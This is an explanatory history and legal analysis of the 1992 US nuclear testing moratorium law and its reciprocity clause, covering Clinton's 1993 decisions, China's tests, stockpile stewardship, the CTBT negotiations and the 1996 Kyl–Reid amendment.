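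**The law does not define "nuclear test".** Section 507 defines only "modern safety feature" and "joint resolution". The trigger is also worded more broadly than the ban. The United States may not carry out an underground test of nuclear weapons, but any foreign "nuclear test" will lift the ban. An atmospheric explosion would count, and perhaps also one that a state called peaceful, as India did with its first in 1974. Very small explosions raise the hardest questions, and the text sets no minimum size.

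**A foreign test lifts the prohibition automatically and completely.** There is no waiting period or vote, and the American response does not have to match the foreign test in number or size. If a small state set off a single one-kiloton explosion, the United States could carry out a long series of much larger ones, including tests of the new designs that the law had excluded between 1993 and 1996. It would have no quota and would not have to send Congress a report under section 507. The main limits would come from the treaties of 1963 and 1974, which still confine American tests to underground explosions of no more than 150 kilotons, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) notes.

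Once a foreign state tests, the American ban ends, and Congress would have to pass a new law to restore it, which the President could veto. This is true even if the state tests only once, apologises and joins a test ban treaty the next day.

**The United States may resume testing but does not have to.** If another country tests, the clause removes one obstacle to American testing, the legal prohibition, but it does not order a test or provide money for one.

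The clause contains no other exception to the ban, even for an emergency or a faulty warhead, and the allowance for a yearly reliability test ends with the report periods. If American scientists found a serious defect while no foreign state was testing, the President would need a new law to carry out even one test. The final text did less to answer this part of Bush's objection than any other.

Horsford's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a replacement that differs on most of these points. Steven Horsford represents Nevada, where any test would take place. Under his proposal, a foreign test would not by itself lift the ban. The President would have to give Congress at least 180 days' notice, with reasons and a cost estimate. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution of approval, with the votes of two-thirds of all senators. The amendment also defines an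 explosive test and adds a second ground for testing, a technical need that named officials must agree on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* likewise centres on a formal finding about the warheads.

Horsford's text would make it much harder to resume testing by mistake or on thin evidence. It would also weaken the threat to a rival, because the rival could expect that 34 senators might block an American response. The 1992 wording protects less against a mistaken resumption but deters rivals better, since no minority in Congress can keep the ban in place after a clear foreign test.

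### How a broad trigger shortens a ban

The number of states that can set off a trigger affects how long a ban is likely to last. To illustrate, suppose each state independently has a 5 per cent chance of testing in any given year, a figure invented for this example.

If a ban depends on one state that has a 5 per cent chance of testing each year, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If it depends on four such states acting independently, the chance falls to 0.95^40, or about 13 per cent. Four was the number of recognised nuclear powers besides the United States in 1992. When each of *n* states has a yearly chance *p* of testing, the ban lasts *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). At 5 per cent, a ban that depends on one state is more likely than not to last 13 years, while one that depends on four is more likely than not to end within four years.

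A broad trigger also gives each state less to gain by not testing. Suppose Russia wants the United States not to test, and firmly decides not to test for ten years itself. This decision raises the American ban's chance of lasting from 60 to 100 per cent if the ban depends on Russia alone, but only from 13 to about 21 per cent if it depends on Russia and three others, because a test by any of the other three would still end it.

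Real states are not equally likely to test, and the most likely ones matter far more than the total number. If the ban depends on one state with a 5 per cent yearly chance of testing and three with a 1 per cent chance each, it has about a 44 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Subsection (f) covers every foreign state, but most have no weapons programme and add almost nothing to the risk. Under the 1992 wording, one new state determined to test could add more risk than all the others combined.

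The estimate of how long the four-state ban would last is probably too low because it assumes that states decide independently. One country's test can provoke another's, as when Pakistan followed India in 1998, but the first test already ends the ban, so the tests that follow don't shorten it further. If the four states always tested or refrained together, the ban would last as long as one that depended on a single state. If they only sometimes followed one another, the chance of the ban lasting ten years would be between 13 and 60 per cent.

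### Where the clause sits in the US Code

The US Code arranges federal laws by subject, and Congress has moved subsection (f) within it twice. At first, all of section 507 appeared as a note under section 2121 of title 42, which covers public health and welfare and much of US atomic energy law. A note in the Code has the same legal force as a numbered section but is easier to overlook.

In 2003 Congress moved (f) alone to title 50 of the U.S. Code, where it became section 2530. The act that ordered the move misnumbered the 1992 law as "102–337" instead of 102-377, but the Code's editors moved the right clause "to reflect the probable intent of Congress", according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The other subsections remain in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, which still prints their expired rules on reports and quotas, with a line in place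 of (f) marking its transfer.

In January 2013 Congress re-enacted the clause word for word and added alongside it a ban on spending money to maintain the ability to test in the atmosphere. On 18 December 2025, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) moved the laws on the U.S. nuclear weapons programme into title 10, which covers the armed forces. It repealed section 2530 of title 50, according to Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 6121*, a page on a legal research site. The reciprocity clause is now section 6121(a) of title 10, and the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025) has the same wording as in 1992. Horsford's amendment, which the House published in June 2026, uses the new number. Many accounts still cite title 50, including the Congressional Research Service's, published two days before the change.

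The latest move only gave the clause a new number, and its wording was 33 years old. But a week before the defence bill became law, The Washington Times (2025) reported that the bill would end the American moratorium, because its wording would allow the United States to test in response to North Korea's explosions. Congress kept the date of 30 September 1996 both times it re-enacted the clause, so neither version restarted the count of foreign tests.

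After the 2003 move, a foreign test would probably still lift the bar on funds as well as the ban on testing. A very literal reader could argue otherwise, because subsection (a) allows spending only on tests that "this section" permits, and subsection (f), which lifts the ban, is no longer in that section. The argument is weak, because Congress was reorganising the Code in 2003 and gave no sign of wanting to change the rules on testing. Subsection (f) also lifts the prohibition on American nuclear testing as a whole, which suggests that it covers funding too.

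## Why did the United States not resume testing in 1993, when the law allowed it and China tested?

When the nine-month halt ended on 1 July 1993, the laboratories could test again only if the President had sent Congress the required report at least 90 days earlier.

Bush had sent a report on 19 January, the day before he left office. According to the White House's *Presidential Review Directive/NSC-19* (1993), the report contained no schedule for test talks with Russia, no plan for a comprehensive ban and no schedule of safety tests, all of which the law required. The new President, Bill Clinton, told Congress on 12 February that the report did not comply with the law and that he would send his own.

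Bush's officials had also notified Russia of a test planned for 28 July, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *The Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993), a record of talks between American arms control experts and Chinese weapons scientists. The Council is an environmental group that campaigned for a test ban. Icecap, as the test was code-named, was a joint British and American test, and workers had already drilled its shaft in Nevada. Clinton's officials told Moscow that they had postponed the test.

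The directive, dated 3 March, ordered officials to review testing policy by the end of the month. They were to identify "a limited program of U.S. nuclear testing" that the law would allow, which suggests that the White House expected some tests. They also had to consider whether the United States should observe a treaty ban if another nuclear power kept testing, and whether it mattered which one. Nearly the same question arose that autumn, when China tested.

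### The agencies and the "political deal"

Thomas Graham had become acting director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency because Clinton had not yet appointed anyone to lead it. The post gave him a vote on arms control questions in the National Security Council, where the President's senior advisers meet. Graham recalls that every other national security agency wanted to carry out five tests a year for three years and then sign a treaty. Most of them also wanted the treaty to permit explosions of up to one kiloton. According to von Hippel's *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (1995), that proposal failed after someone leaked it to The Washington Post and the senators behind the 1992 law sent Clinton a stiff letter.

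Graham opposed the tests mainly because of the NPT. In April 1995 its members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely, and states without nuclear weapons regarded a test ban as part of what the nuclear powers owed them. Graham doubted that negotiators could finish a ban by then. If the United States and Britain were testing in Nevada, and Russia and France had resumed in response, he thought the members would probably not agree to a permanent extension. He also asked how Washington could persuade Ukraine to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory while promoting the value of such weapons by testing its own.

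The agencies' deputy heads discussed testing on 30 April, according to the Clinton Presidential Library's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban*, and the agency heads met twice in May. Graham says that at both May meetings, Secretary of State Warren Christopher and Defense Secretary Les Aspin argued that the government should conduct 15 tests because the political deal of autumn 1992 was for 15.

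The text of the law does not support them, because it set 15 tests as a maximum and required a justification for each. Still, allowing some tests had helped persuade senators with doubts about a ban to vote for one, and they might have felt cheated if Clinton had given up the tests. Graham understood that Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, later consulted senior members of Congress, including Nunn and Exon, and that they assured him Congress would support a longer moratorium. If so, two of the senators best placed to complain about a broken bargain did not insist on the tests.

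The first May meeting ended without a decision. Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, said she had not had time to study the question and asked for two more weeks. When someone pointed out that her department's officials already opposed an extension, she replied that she was the secretary.

### O'Leary's review

O'Leary was a lawyer who had worked for a power company and had no background in nuclear weapons. Her staff had expected her to approve six tests each for Livermore and Los Alamos (the two laboratories that design American warheads) and three for Britain. Instead, she held two sessions in May to hear arguments for and against the tests.

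The laboratory directors and their weapons chiefs attended, and O'Leary invited four outsiders. Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, had written reports for congressional supporters of a test ban. Sidney Drell, a physicist, had chaired a panel on warhead safety, and James Schlesinger had been secretary of both defence and energy. The fourth, von Hippel, had just written a paper against further tests. Daniel Ellsberg, by then a disarmament activist, had passed it to senior officials.

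One of the weapons chiefs, George Miller of Livermore, later described the proposed tests to von Hippel. Some would help put insensitive high explosive into warheads for the Navy. Others would check one warhead of each type in the stockpile. The laboratories also wanted to develop designs with a wider margin between success and failure, fill gaps in their understanding of weapons physics, and study devices that other countries or groups might build.

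The law did not provide for many of the purposes on this list. Tests of insensitive explosive counted as safety tests, but the reliability exception allowed only one test of an existing warhead per report period. The law had no category for the other purposes, although the laboratories could have collected some of the data during a permitted test.

The safety tests had another problem. The law allowed the laboratories to test a safety feature only if the President planned to install it, and the armed services did not want the features. Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council compared the Energy Department's estimates of December 1990 with the services' positions in 1991 and 1992:

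| Warhead | Proposed safety features | Tests needed, by the department's estimate | Position of the Pentagon or Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| W76 (Trident submarine missile) | Insensitive explosive, fire-resistant pit | 3 | No change needed |
| W88 (Trident submarine missile) | Insensitive explosive, fire-resistant pit | 2–4 | No change needed |
| W78 (Minuteman land-based missile) | Insensitive explosive, fire-resistant pit | 2 | No change needed |
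| W80 (cruise missiles) | Fire-resistant pit | 2 | Not worth the cost |
| B61 (aircraft bomb) | Fire-resistant pit | 1 | Not worth the cost |

The department's estimates add up to between 10 and 12 safety tests, but if the services installed nothing, the law allowed none.

The Navy resisted insensitive explosive because it could make warheads larger and heavier, which would shorten the missiles' range. The change might also have achieved little, because the fuel in the Trident missile could detonate in an accident and set off even the insensitive explosive. A real improvement would have required new missiles as well as new warheads. The Navy said it had already removed the most likely danger, a crane dropping a fully armed missile, by loading missiles and warheads into submarines separately. Graham puts the cost of the proposed safety devices at about $6 billion.

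Graham, von Hippel and Paine wanted a test ban, so they had reason to stress the services' reluctance. But the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear weapons had told Congress in March 1992 that there was too little evidence to justify changing the Trident warheads or their missiles' fuel. He was working for Bush, who wanted to keep testing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Break Nuclear `Addiction'* also reported in June 1993 that the Pentagon would not install the upgrades on missiles in service, and that the law forbade testing them unless it did.

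The case for reliability tests was no stronger. Von Hippel recalls no specific concern about any warhead, and wrote in 1995 that there were no "problems to be fixed". O'Leary took two laboratory experts to the second cabinet-level meeting in late May. According to Graham, they said the stockpile would have no safety or reliability problems for at least ten years even if the government did nothing, and that they could probably deal with later faults without testing. After hearing this, Clinton would have found it hard to certify that a reliability test was vital to national security.

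The remaining tests were British. In one, Icecap, scientists planned to chill a warhead with dry ice to find out whether the cold of space would affect it. Schlesinger wanted Britain to be able to test, and argued that if it did, the United States should too: "Might as well be hung for a sheep as a lamb." Graham thought that neither the laboratories nor Congress would accept a programme only for Britain.

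Drell's argument for testing was political. He thought the laboratory directors would support a test ban treaty only if they got the tests, and the administration would need their support when it asked the Senate to ratify one. His argument had some merit, because when the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, its opponents questioned whether warheads could be maintained without tests. But they also doubted that anyone could verify the ban, and 15 more American tests would not have eased that doubt.

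### The laboratories' price

The case for testing did not persuade O'Leary. Von Hippel recalls that Al Narath, director of Sandia, the laboratory that designs the warheads' electronics, then suggested a bargain. Narath said in effect that the laboratories could agree with her if she gave them as much money for not testing as they had received for testing.

Von Hippel gave this version from memory 26 years later, but he had already written in 1995 that the meeting produced the beginnings of a costly programme to preserve the laboratories' skills and funding. O'Leary similarly called support for the programme "the price we pay to forswear nuclear testing", Physics Today reported in November 1995.

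The programme was stockpile stewardship, which keeps warheads safe and working without nuclear explosions. According to Spivey's *The architect of stockpile stewardship* (2020), Victor Reis, who took charge of the Energy Department's weapons work in August 1993, developed it with the laboratories' leaders. Clinton made it official policy on 3 November in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-15* (1993).

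Under stewardship, technicians take warheads out of service and inspect them for signs of ageing. Scientists set off the chemical explosive around a substitute core and record how the core compresses, and they use lasers to reproduce some conditions inside a nuclear explosion. They also build computer models of warheads and check them against records of about a thousand past tests. If a model correctly reproduces an old test, they have more reason to trust its predictions about aged warheads.

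When von Hippel joined the White House staff in September 1993, Robert Bell, the National Security Council official in charge of arms control, was making the budget office set aside at least $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons programme. Bell also told it to give the laboratories great freedom in spending the money. This floor was about a fifth below the $4.5 billion that Congress had provided for weapons work in 1992, so it limited the post-Cold War cuts without reversing them. It protected the whole weapons programme, of which testing was a small part, at only about $500 million a year.

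Spending on stewardship soon rose, and the administration asked for about $4 billion for fiscal 1996. Each laboratory director named new facilities as essential to supporting a test ban. Livermore's choice was the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that eventually cost $3.5 billion. Von Hippel considers the laser a lifeline for Livermore, which some officials had thought redundant after the Cold War.

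The money gave the laboratories a reason to accept the moratorium. By September, O'Leary was telling Clinton that the laboratories had become convinced stewardship was the best way to maintain the arsenal under a test ban.

### Clinton's decision of 3 July

At the end of the second May meeting, O'Leary, Graham and John Gibbons, the White House science adviser, supported a longer moratorium, while Christopher and Aspin still wanted the 15 tests. Graham recalls that General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, deferred to O'Leary and wanted tests only if she said he needed them.

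Von Hippel, who heard about the discussions second-hand, lists Powell among the opponents of extending the moratorium. The Los Angeles Times' June editorial *An Option That's Too Expensive* also reported that the Joint Chiefs favoured more tests. Graham may have remembered Powell as more neutral than he was. The newspaper otherwise confirms Graham's account, with O'Leary, Gibbons and the arms control agency against testing and the State Department and laboratories in favour.

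Graham also misremembers a smaller detail, describing Reis as already being one of O'Leary's senior aides in May, when Reis still worked for the Pentagon.

In June, newspapers reported a compromise under which the United States would conduct six tests and Britain three, which neither Graham nor von Hippel mentions. According to The Independent's *Clinton to extend ban on nuclear testing*, Clinton first leaned towards 15 tests and then towards nine. By the end of the month he was choosing between the nine tests, an unconditional 12-month extension of the moratorium, and an extension that would let the United States test if another nuclear power tested first. British officials lobbied him to allow testing, but 36 senators and 100 members of the House publicly asked him to extend the moratorium. Some senators called for a "no first test" policy similar to the third option.

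Graham and von Hippel describe how opponents of testing won the argument inside the government, but Clinton was also responding to Congress. Its members could do little under the 1992 law to stop the tests, but they could make testing politically damaging for him. The Independent attributed his final change of position to their demands.

Clinton announced on 3 July that he would extend the moratorium until at least the end of September 1994, "as long as no other nation tests". In doing so, he permanently gave up the first five tests. He explained in *The President's Radio Address* (1993) that a review had found American weapons safe and reliable. He saw more value in further tests than von Hippel did, accepting that they could bring some improvements and help the country prepare for a ban. But he judged that testing would do more harm than good, because it would undermine efforts to stop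 the spread of nuclear weapons and lead other countries to resume testing.

He then said that if another country broke the moratorium, he would order the Energy Department to prepare for more tests while he sought approval from Congress. He did not promise to conduct any. He also offered Congress more power than the law gave it, since section 507 did not require its approval.

Clinton's formal order, Presidential Decision Directive 11, remains unpublished, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the November directive repeats its condition that no other country test. In August the Pentagon agency that studied the effects of nuclear weapons cancelled the last American test on its schedule but kept its Nevada test complex ready for later use, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon Cancels Last Scheduled Nuclear Test* (1993).

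### China prepares to test

Clinton's condition depended in practice on China, the only recognised nuclear power that had not stopped testing.

Chinese weapons scientists had told the American visitors in Beijing in early June that they objected to the United States stopping its tests only if others did, because it had tested about 1,000 times and China 38. They argued that the United States should stop first, without linking its decision to China's. Paine conceded that this was fair but said it was not good politics. He added that the condition was useful if countries believed they could restrain the United States by not testing.

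The scientists also said that China needed a few more tests to develop insensitive high explosive, a safety feature the American Navy had turned down, and that they were not sure they would finish by 1996. Thomas Cochran, another visitor, asked whether China's schedule depended on its own security needs rather than on how often the United States tested. One of the scientists answered by describing the work on explosives. If China was testing to complete a weapon, an American threat to resume testing was unlikely to stop it.

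American intelligence detected preparations at the Chinese test site in late August. According to Graham, the President's senior advisers met in the White House Situation Room in early September, and many people expected the moratorium to collapse there. Lake asked whether the government should now carry out the 15 tests, since both the law and the President's policy depended on other nations not testing. After a silence, Aspin replied, "Our policy should not be determined by what some people in Beijing do!" Christopher and everyone else agreed.

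In May, both men had wanted 15 tests. Aspin's reason for not testing resembled Bush's objection to the law's condition, although Bush had wanted to keep testing even if other countries stopped, and Aspin now wanted to refrain even if China tested.

Graham is the only source for this exchange, and the unanimity he remembers may not have settled the matter. On 17 September O'Leary told Clinton in a letter, the Department of Energy's *Memorandum for the President of the United States* (1993), that he urgently needed to reinforce his commitment to the moratorium, which suggests that she still thought the policy was at risk. Von Hippel, who had just started work at the White House, wrote to Gibbons that month, urging him not to let Clinton carry out his July warning.

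O'Leary argued that a threat to resume testing would probably not change China's plans. The United States would need six to nine months of technical and procedural work before it could test. If it resumed, she expected the other three nuclear powers to follow, and Yeltsin would face pressure to test at a difficult political moment. Preparations would also take resources from stewardship. She recommended that Clinton speak publicly in favour of the moratorium, contact the Chinese leaders himself, and ask the leaders of Russia, France and Britain to do the same. The Chinese would soon finish filling the shaft above their device, so Clinton had about a week to speak out.

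### What Clinton did after the test

China exploded the device on 5 October, which was still the evening of 4 October in Washington. More than 20 countries had asked China not to test, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993). Von Hippel had also sent an appeal through an intermediary to Hu Side, a leader of the Chinese weapons laboratory and the host of the June talks.

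The Chinese test did not change the conditions Clinton had to meet to resume testing, because the 1992 law's reciprocity clause covered only foreign tests after 30 September 1996. If Graham quotes him correctly, Lake was therefore wrong to say that the legislation depended on what other nations did in 1993.

China's test broke a condition that Clinton himself had set in a speech and a directive, so he could waive it without asking Congress, as Eisenhower had done after the Soviet tests of November 1958.

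Clinton carried out part of his warning. On the day of the test he directed the Energy Department to make the United States able to test in 1994, provided that it met the law's reporting and review conditions that spring. He said his final decision would depend on how much tests would improve the arsenal, how far China and others responded to his call for a global moratorium, how the treaty talks were going, and how American tests would affect efforts to stop proliferation. Graham's and von Hippel's accounts both omit this order and so make the decision to hold look firmer than it was.

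It is hard to tell how much the order changed at the test site. In July Clinton had already told the department to remain able to resume testing. The November directive required the department to be able to conduct a test within six months until fiscal 1996, and within two to three years after that. But under the directive, stewardship would go ahead whether or not Clinton asked Congress for tests.

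The law's timetable also made a quick response impossible. If Clinton had reported in the spring of 1994 and waited out the 90 days, the United States could not have tested until that summer or autumn, most of a year after China's test.

Clinton never asked Congress for tests. On 15 March 1994 he extended the moratorium to September 1995, according to *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban*, a chronology written for Congress (Medalia, 2005). By doing so he gave up five more of the permitted tests. China tested twice more that year. In January 1995 Clinton extended the moratorium again, this time until a comprehensive test ban entered into force. According to Medalia, the new commitment assumed that countries would sign the treaty before 30 September 1996, but it no longer depended on whether they tested in the meantime.

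## Did the law help to bring about the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids all nuclear explosions, opened for signature on 24 September 1996. The 1992 law's ban on American tests took effect six days later, at the end of 30 September. The law also required the President to plan for a worldwide ban by that date. The closeness of the dates is some evidence that Congress set the treaty's timetable, though other deadlines also pointed to late 1996 and some of the pressure for a ban predated the law.

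The administration worked to meet the date set in the law. When Clinton extended the moratorium in January 1995, he assumed that a treaty would be signed by then. Defense Secretary William Perry repeated the assumption that July in a letter to Exon, printed in the Congressional Record (1995). No diplomatic commitment named that day, so the administration almost certainly took it from the law.

### The talks in Geneva and the extension of the NPT

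Negotiations began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a standing body of just under forty members that acts only when no member objects.

At first all five nuclear powers wanted the treaty to allow some explosions. In August 1995 Richard Bryan, a senator from Nevada, summarised press reports of their positions. The United States wanted to allow tests with a nuclear yield of up to four pounds of TNT, Britain up to 100 pounds, Russia up to ten tons and France up to 100 or 200 tons. China wanted an exemption for "peaceful" explosions, which other countries could not have told apart from weapon tests.

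The United States also wanted the right to leave the treaty easily after ten years. Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island said this worried countries that suspected the nuclear powers did not mean to stop testing for good. Clinton dropped the demand early in 1995, shortly before the members of the NPT met to decide how long to extend that treaty.

In May 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it without time limit. In return, the five nuclear powers promised to complete a test ban treaty by the end of 1996. Senator Carl Levin of Michigan told colleagues that the United States had won the extension "based on our commitment to a comprehensive test ban treaty". The promise applied to all five powers, while the law covered only American testing and British tests in Nevada. Its deadline was also looser than the law's, since the diplomats could have met it by finishing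 in December.

The law may have contributed to this bargain. Thomas Graham opposed American tests in 1993 because he expected them to spoil the NPT conference. If he was right, the halt that Congress began in 1992 helped secure the extension, and the promise that came with it then put pressure on the other four powers. The diplomats could also have taken the 1996 date from the American law, which was more than two years old by then, but the order of events does not prove that they did.

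### The last French and Chinese tests

China tested on 15 May 1995, within days of the extension. On 13 June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would end its three-year halt and carry out eight tests in the South Pacific by the end of May 1996. According to *Nuclear Weapons*, a briefing for Congress (Medalia, 2002), the French armed services reportedly wanted to check existing warheads, validate a new one and develop a computer simulation that would make further tests unnecessary.

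Many governments protested. On 10 August 1995 France said that it would stop testing for good after the series and support a treaty banning every nuclear explosion. It carried out six of the eight planned tests between 5 September 1995 and 27 January 1996. Chirac announced the end of French testing two days after the last one.

China tested again in August 1995 and on 8 June and 29 July 1996. It announced that the July test was its last and began a moratorium the next day. In all, France and China conducted ten tests between the NPT extension and the opening of the test ban treaty for signature.

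A ban with a known starting date gives governments a reason to test before it begins. Jon Kyl, a Republican senator from Arizona, made this point in a June 1996 speech in the Congressional Record (1996). He said France had tested until it was confident of its weapons and only then agreed to join a ban. One purpose of the French tests, collecting data for a simulator, supports his point, because a country most needs such data when it expects to lose the ability to test.

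France, however, was probably preparing for the treaty rather than the American deadline. Chirac announced the test series a month after the nuclear powers had promised a treaty, and he planned to finish it four months before the deadline.

The Chinese record shows a smaller effect. China conducted 38 tests from 1964 to 1992, about 1.3 a year, and seven from 1993 to 1996, about 1.75 a year. But it had already tested twice in 1992, before the law passed, and it never tested more than twice a year in the next four years. The approach of a ban seems to have had more effect on when China stopped testing than on how often it tested.

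In January 1996 China's president, Jiang Zemin, told three visiting senators that if a treaty took effect by the end of the year, China would complete its tests by then. John Glenn of Ohio, one of the three, reported the conversation in the Senate debate of 26 June, printed in the Congressional Record (1996). By Glenn's account, Jiang did not mention the American law.

The final tests also made it easier for France and China to accept a complete ban. France had reportedly wanted to allow explosions of 100 tons or more, but gave up that position once it had scheduled its last series of tests. Sidney Drell had expected that final tests would also make it easier for the American laboratories to accept a ban.

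Congress could have discouraged the foreign tests by applying the reciprocity clause from 1993, but China's test that October would then have cancelled the ban three years before it was due to begin.

### From four pounds to zero

While France prepared its tests, the Senate argued about much smaller ones. In a hydronuclear experiment, scientists set off chemical explosives around plutonium or uranium but alter the device so that it releases very little nuclear energy. By American convention, the nuclear yield stays below the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. Los Alamos had done such experiments during the 1958–61 moratorium.

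In the summer of 1995 the Senate Armed Services Committee put $50 million into the annual defence bill to prepare for hydronuclear experiments. The administration had not asked for the money. The committee also wanted the laboratory directors to compare the costs and benefits of allowing yields of 4, 400, 4,000 and 40,000 pounds. On 4 August Exon and Hatfield proposed to delete the $50 million.

Harry Reid, a Democrat from Nevada, defended it. He said these were safety experiments and "not nuclear tests", and offered to write a four-pound limit into the bill. Kyl cited a Livermore laboratory estimate that a third of the weapon designs deployed between 1958 and 1987 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems. He also argued that a treaty could not sensibly forbid explosions too small for other countries to detect. Dirk Kempthorne of Idaho said the computer models of stockpile stewardship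 would take ten years to build and perhaps another ten to prove accurate.

Exon replied that the plan would breach the 1992 law, which allowed only tests that the President had listed in a report to Congress. He accused the committee of trying "to bust out of the nuclear testing moratorium". Glenn pointed out that another American law imposed sanctions on countries without nuclear weapons if they set off a device with a nuclear yield of one pound, yet the United States would be claiming the right to explosions four times as large.

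In 1992 Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts had told the Senate that a test ban could allow safety tests with yields of a few pounds, but he had since changed his mind. He now said that many NPT members regarded even these tests as nuclear explosions and would reject a treaty that permitted them. The promise of May 1995 had made their view harder to ignore.

Both sides quoted JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon and the Energy Department. Its latest report, dated the day before the debate, came from a panel under Drell. The panel found that the United States could have high confidence in its arsenal, and that nobody had made "a persuasive case" for using hydronuclear tests to detect small changes in current weapons. To keep the yield that low, scientists would have to alter the device so drastically that it no longer behaved like the real weapon. Reid had quoted a passage in favour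 of experiments with explosives and nuclear material, but Exon and Levin pointed out that it referred to experiments that do not reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself.

Tests small enough to fit within a near-complete ban had little value, and the more useful larger tests would have defeated the ban's purpose. At about 500 tons, scientists could study how a warhead's first stage begins to "boost", meaning that fusion of a small amount of gas increases its yield. But such tests could add to long-term confidence in the arsenal only if the laboratories kept doing them, since the weapons to check were those rebuilt years later. JASON concluded that continued testing would turn a complete ban into a treaty that merely limited the size of tests.

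Although the Senate could fund experiments, the President decided what the United States would seek in the Geneva negotiations. On 11 August 1995, Clinton announced that it would seek a "zero yield" treaty, banning nuclear explosions of any size. Britain took the same position that autumn, and Russia followed in April 1996. On 6 June, China dropped its demand that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions.

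Clinton attached a condition, known as Safeguard F. If the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a high level of confidence in a type of weapon essential to deterrence, he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test. This gave the laboratories and the Pentagon some assurance that a complete ban need not be permanent.

The law influenced the zero-yield decision indirectly. Reid maintained that it did not cover the experiments, but it had created a settled policy that Exon and Hatfield could defend. Hatfield, now chairman of the Appropriations Committee, told the Senate that he would do all he could to block money for the experiments. The French announcement, the JASON report and the promise to NPT members explain Clinton's choice of zero yield more directly.

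### The Kyl–Reid amendment

On 18 June 1996, with the talks in Geneva due to end in ten days, Kyl and Reid proposed to replace the 1992 law. Their amendment to the next defence bill, printed in the Congressional Record (1996), would have repealed section 507 altogether, including the reciprocity clause. From 1 October the United States could have tested underground in any fiscal year if it met four conditions:

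- The Senate had not yet consented to a comprehensive test ban treaty.
- The President had sent Congress a report covering that year.
- Ninety days had passed since then.
- Congress had not passed a joint resolution of disapproval in that time.

The President would have had to report by 1 March each year on progress towards a treaty, the safety and reliability of each type of warhead over the next four fiscal years, and plans to retire warheads. The report would also have had to give the number and type of any planned tests and the reasons for them. The table compares this with the 1992 law as it would apply after September 1996.

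| | 1992 law after 30 September 1996 | Kyl–Reid amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What would allow an American test | A foreign test after that date | A presidential report, until the Senate consented to a treaty |
| Waiting period | None | 90 days |
| How Congress could object | By passing a new law | By a joint resolution of disapproval |
| Limit on the number of tests once allowed | None | None |
| British tests in Nevada | No separate provision | One or more in each report period, on the same conditions |

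Once the United States had joined a treaty, the amendment would have barred tests above the treaty's yield limit unless the President withdrew from it in the "supreme national interest".

Kyl mainly argued that the law left a gap. The President's power to test for safety or reliability would end on 30 September, but the treaty would not enter into force until much later, if ever. "What if we do not have a CTBT for 10 years or 15 years?" Kyl asked. Once the treaty was in force, the President could withdraw from it and test in an emergency, as Safeguard F envisaged. Until then, American law would forbid him to test even in an emergency, unless another country tested first. Kyl thought it absurd that the President should have less freedom before the treaty took effect than after it.

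He also objected to the reciprocity clause, for much the same reason as Bush had in 1992. He listed safety, reliability and learning how to disarm a terrorist's bomb as proper reasons for testing.

Kyl, Exon and Nunn read the clause as ending the American restrictions completely if another country tested after 30 September. Kyl also implied, less accurately, that the French and Chinese explosions of the previous year would free the President to test.

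The administration replied in letters to Exon dated 19 June. William Danvers of the National Security Council wrote that the amendment "could not come at a worse time". He warned that other countries might take it as a sign that the United States planned a round of tests between the completion of the treaty and its entry into force. He added that it would loosen the American moratorium just as China, the last country still testing, had announced it would join the others in September. John Holum, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned that the amendment would suggest an American interest in testing "that does not, in fact, exist".

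Danvers also argued that the gap did not matter in practice, because engineers would need a year or more to prepare a test in Nevada and the government could use that time to ask Congress for money and a change in the law. This accounted for the technical delay but not for the political risk that Congress might refuse.

Levin objected on legal grounds that a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect, and that the amendment would authorise tests in that period. Kyl answered that Britain, China, France and Russia would remain free under their own laws to test until the treaty took effect, so they had no reason to complain if the American President could too.

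Kyl offered to delay the vote until the evening of 28 June, after the working day in Geneva had ended. His opponents still feared the effect of a Senate debate in the last days of negotiation, and Exon threatened a long debate if the amendment survived. Kyl's offer addressed the complaint about the date of the vote, but countries would still need to sign the treaty after June, and passing the amendment could have discouraged them from doing so.

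Kyl's proposal went further than the simple extension of existing law he described. It omitted the 1992 law's limit of five tests in each period and its requirement that most tests involve new safety features. Exon challenged Kyl to show where the proposal confined tests to safety and reliability, and it contained no such restriction. Kyl presented Congress's power to disapprove as a safeguard, but conceded to Levin that the President could veto a resolution of disapproval.

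The authority would also have lasted until the Senate consented to a treaty. The Senate rejected the CTBT in 1999 and has never consented to one, so a measure that Kyl presented as a bridge of a few years could have remained in force indefinitely.

The amendment would not have closed the gap at once, either. Each report covered the fiscal years after the one in which the President sent it, so only a report sent by 30 September 1996 could have permitted tests in the following 12 months. The defence bill became law on 23 September, so unless the President had reported within a week, the first test could not have taken place until October 1997.

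On 26 June Hatfield moved to table the amendment (reject it without a direct vote). The Senate agreed by 53 votes to 45, with 12 Republicans joining 41 Democrats. Four Democrats voted with Kyl: both Nevada senators, Louisiana's John Breaux, and Bennett Johnston, who had argued against the moratorium in 1992. The Senate had adopted the original moratorium amendment by 68 to 26, so the margin had shrunk from 42 votes to eight.

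### Why the treaty opened in September

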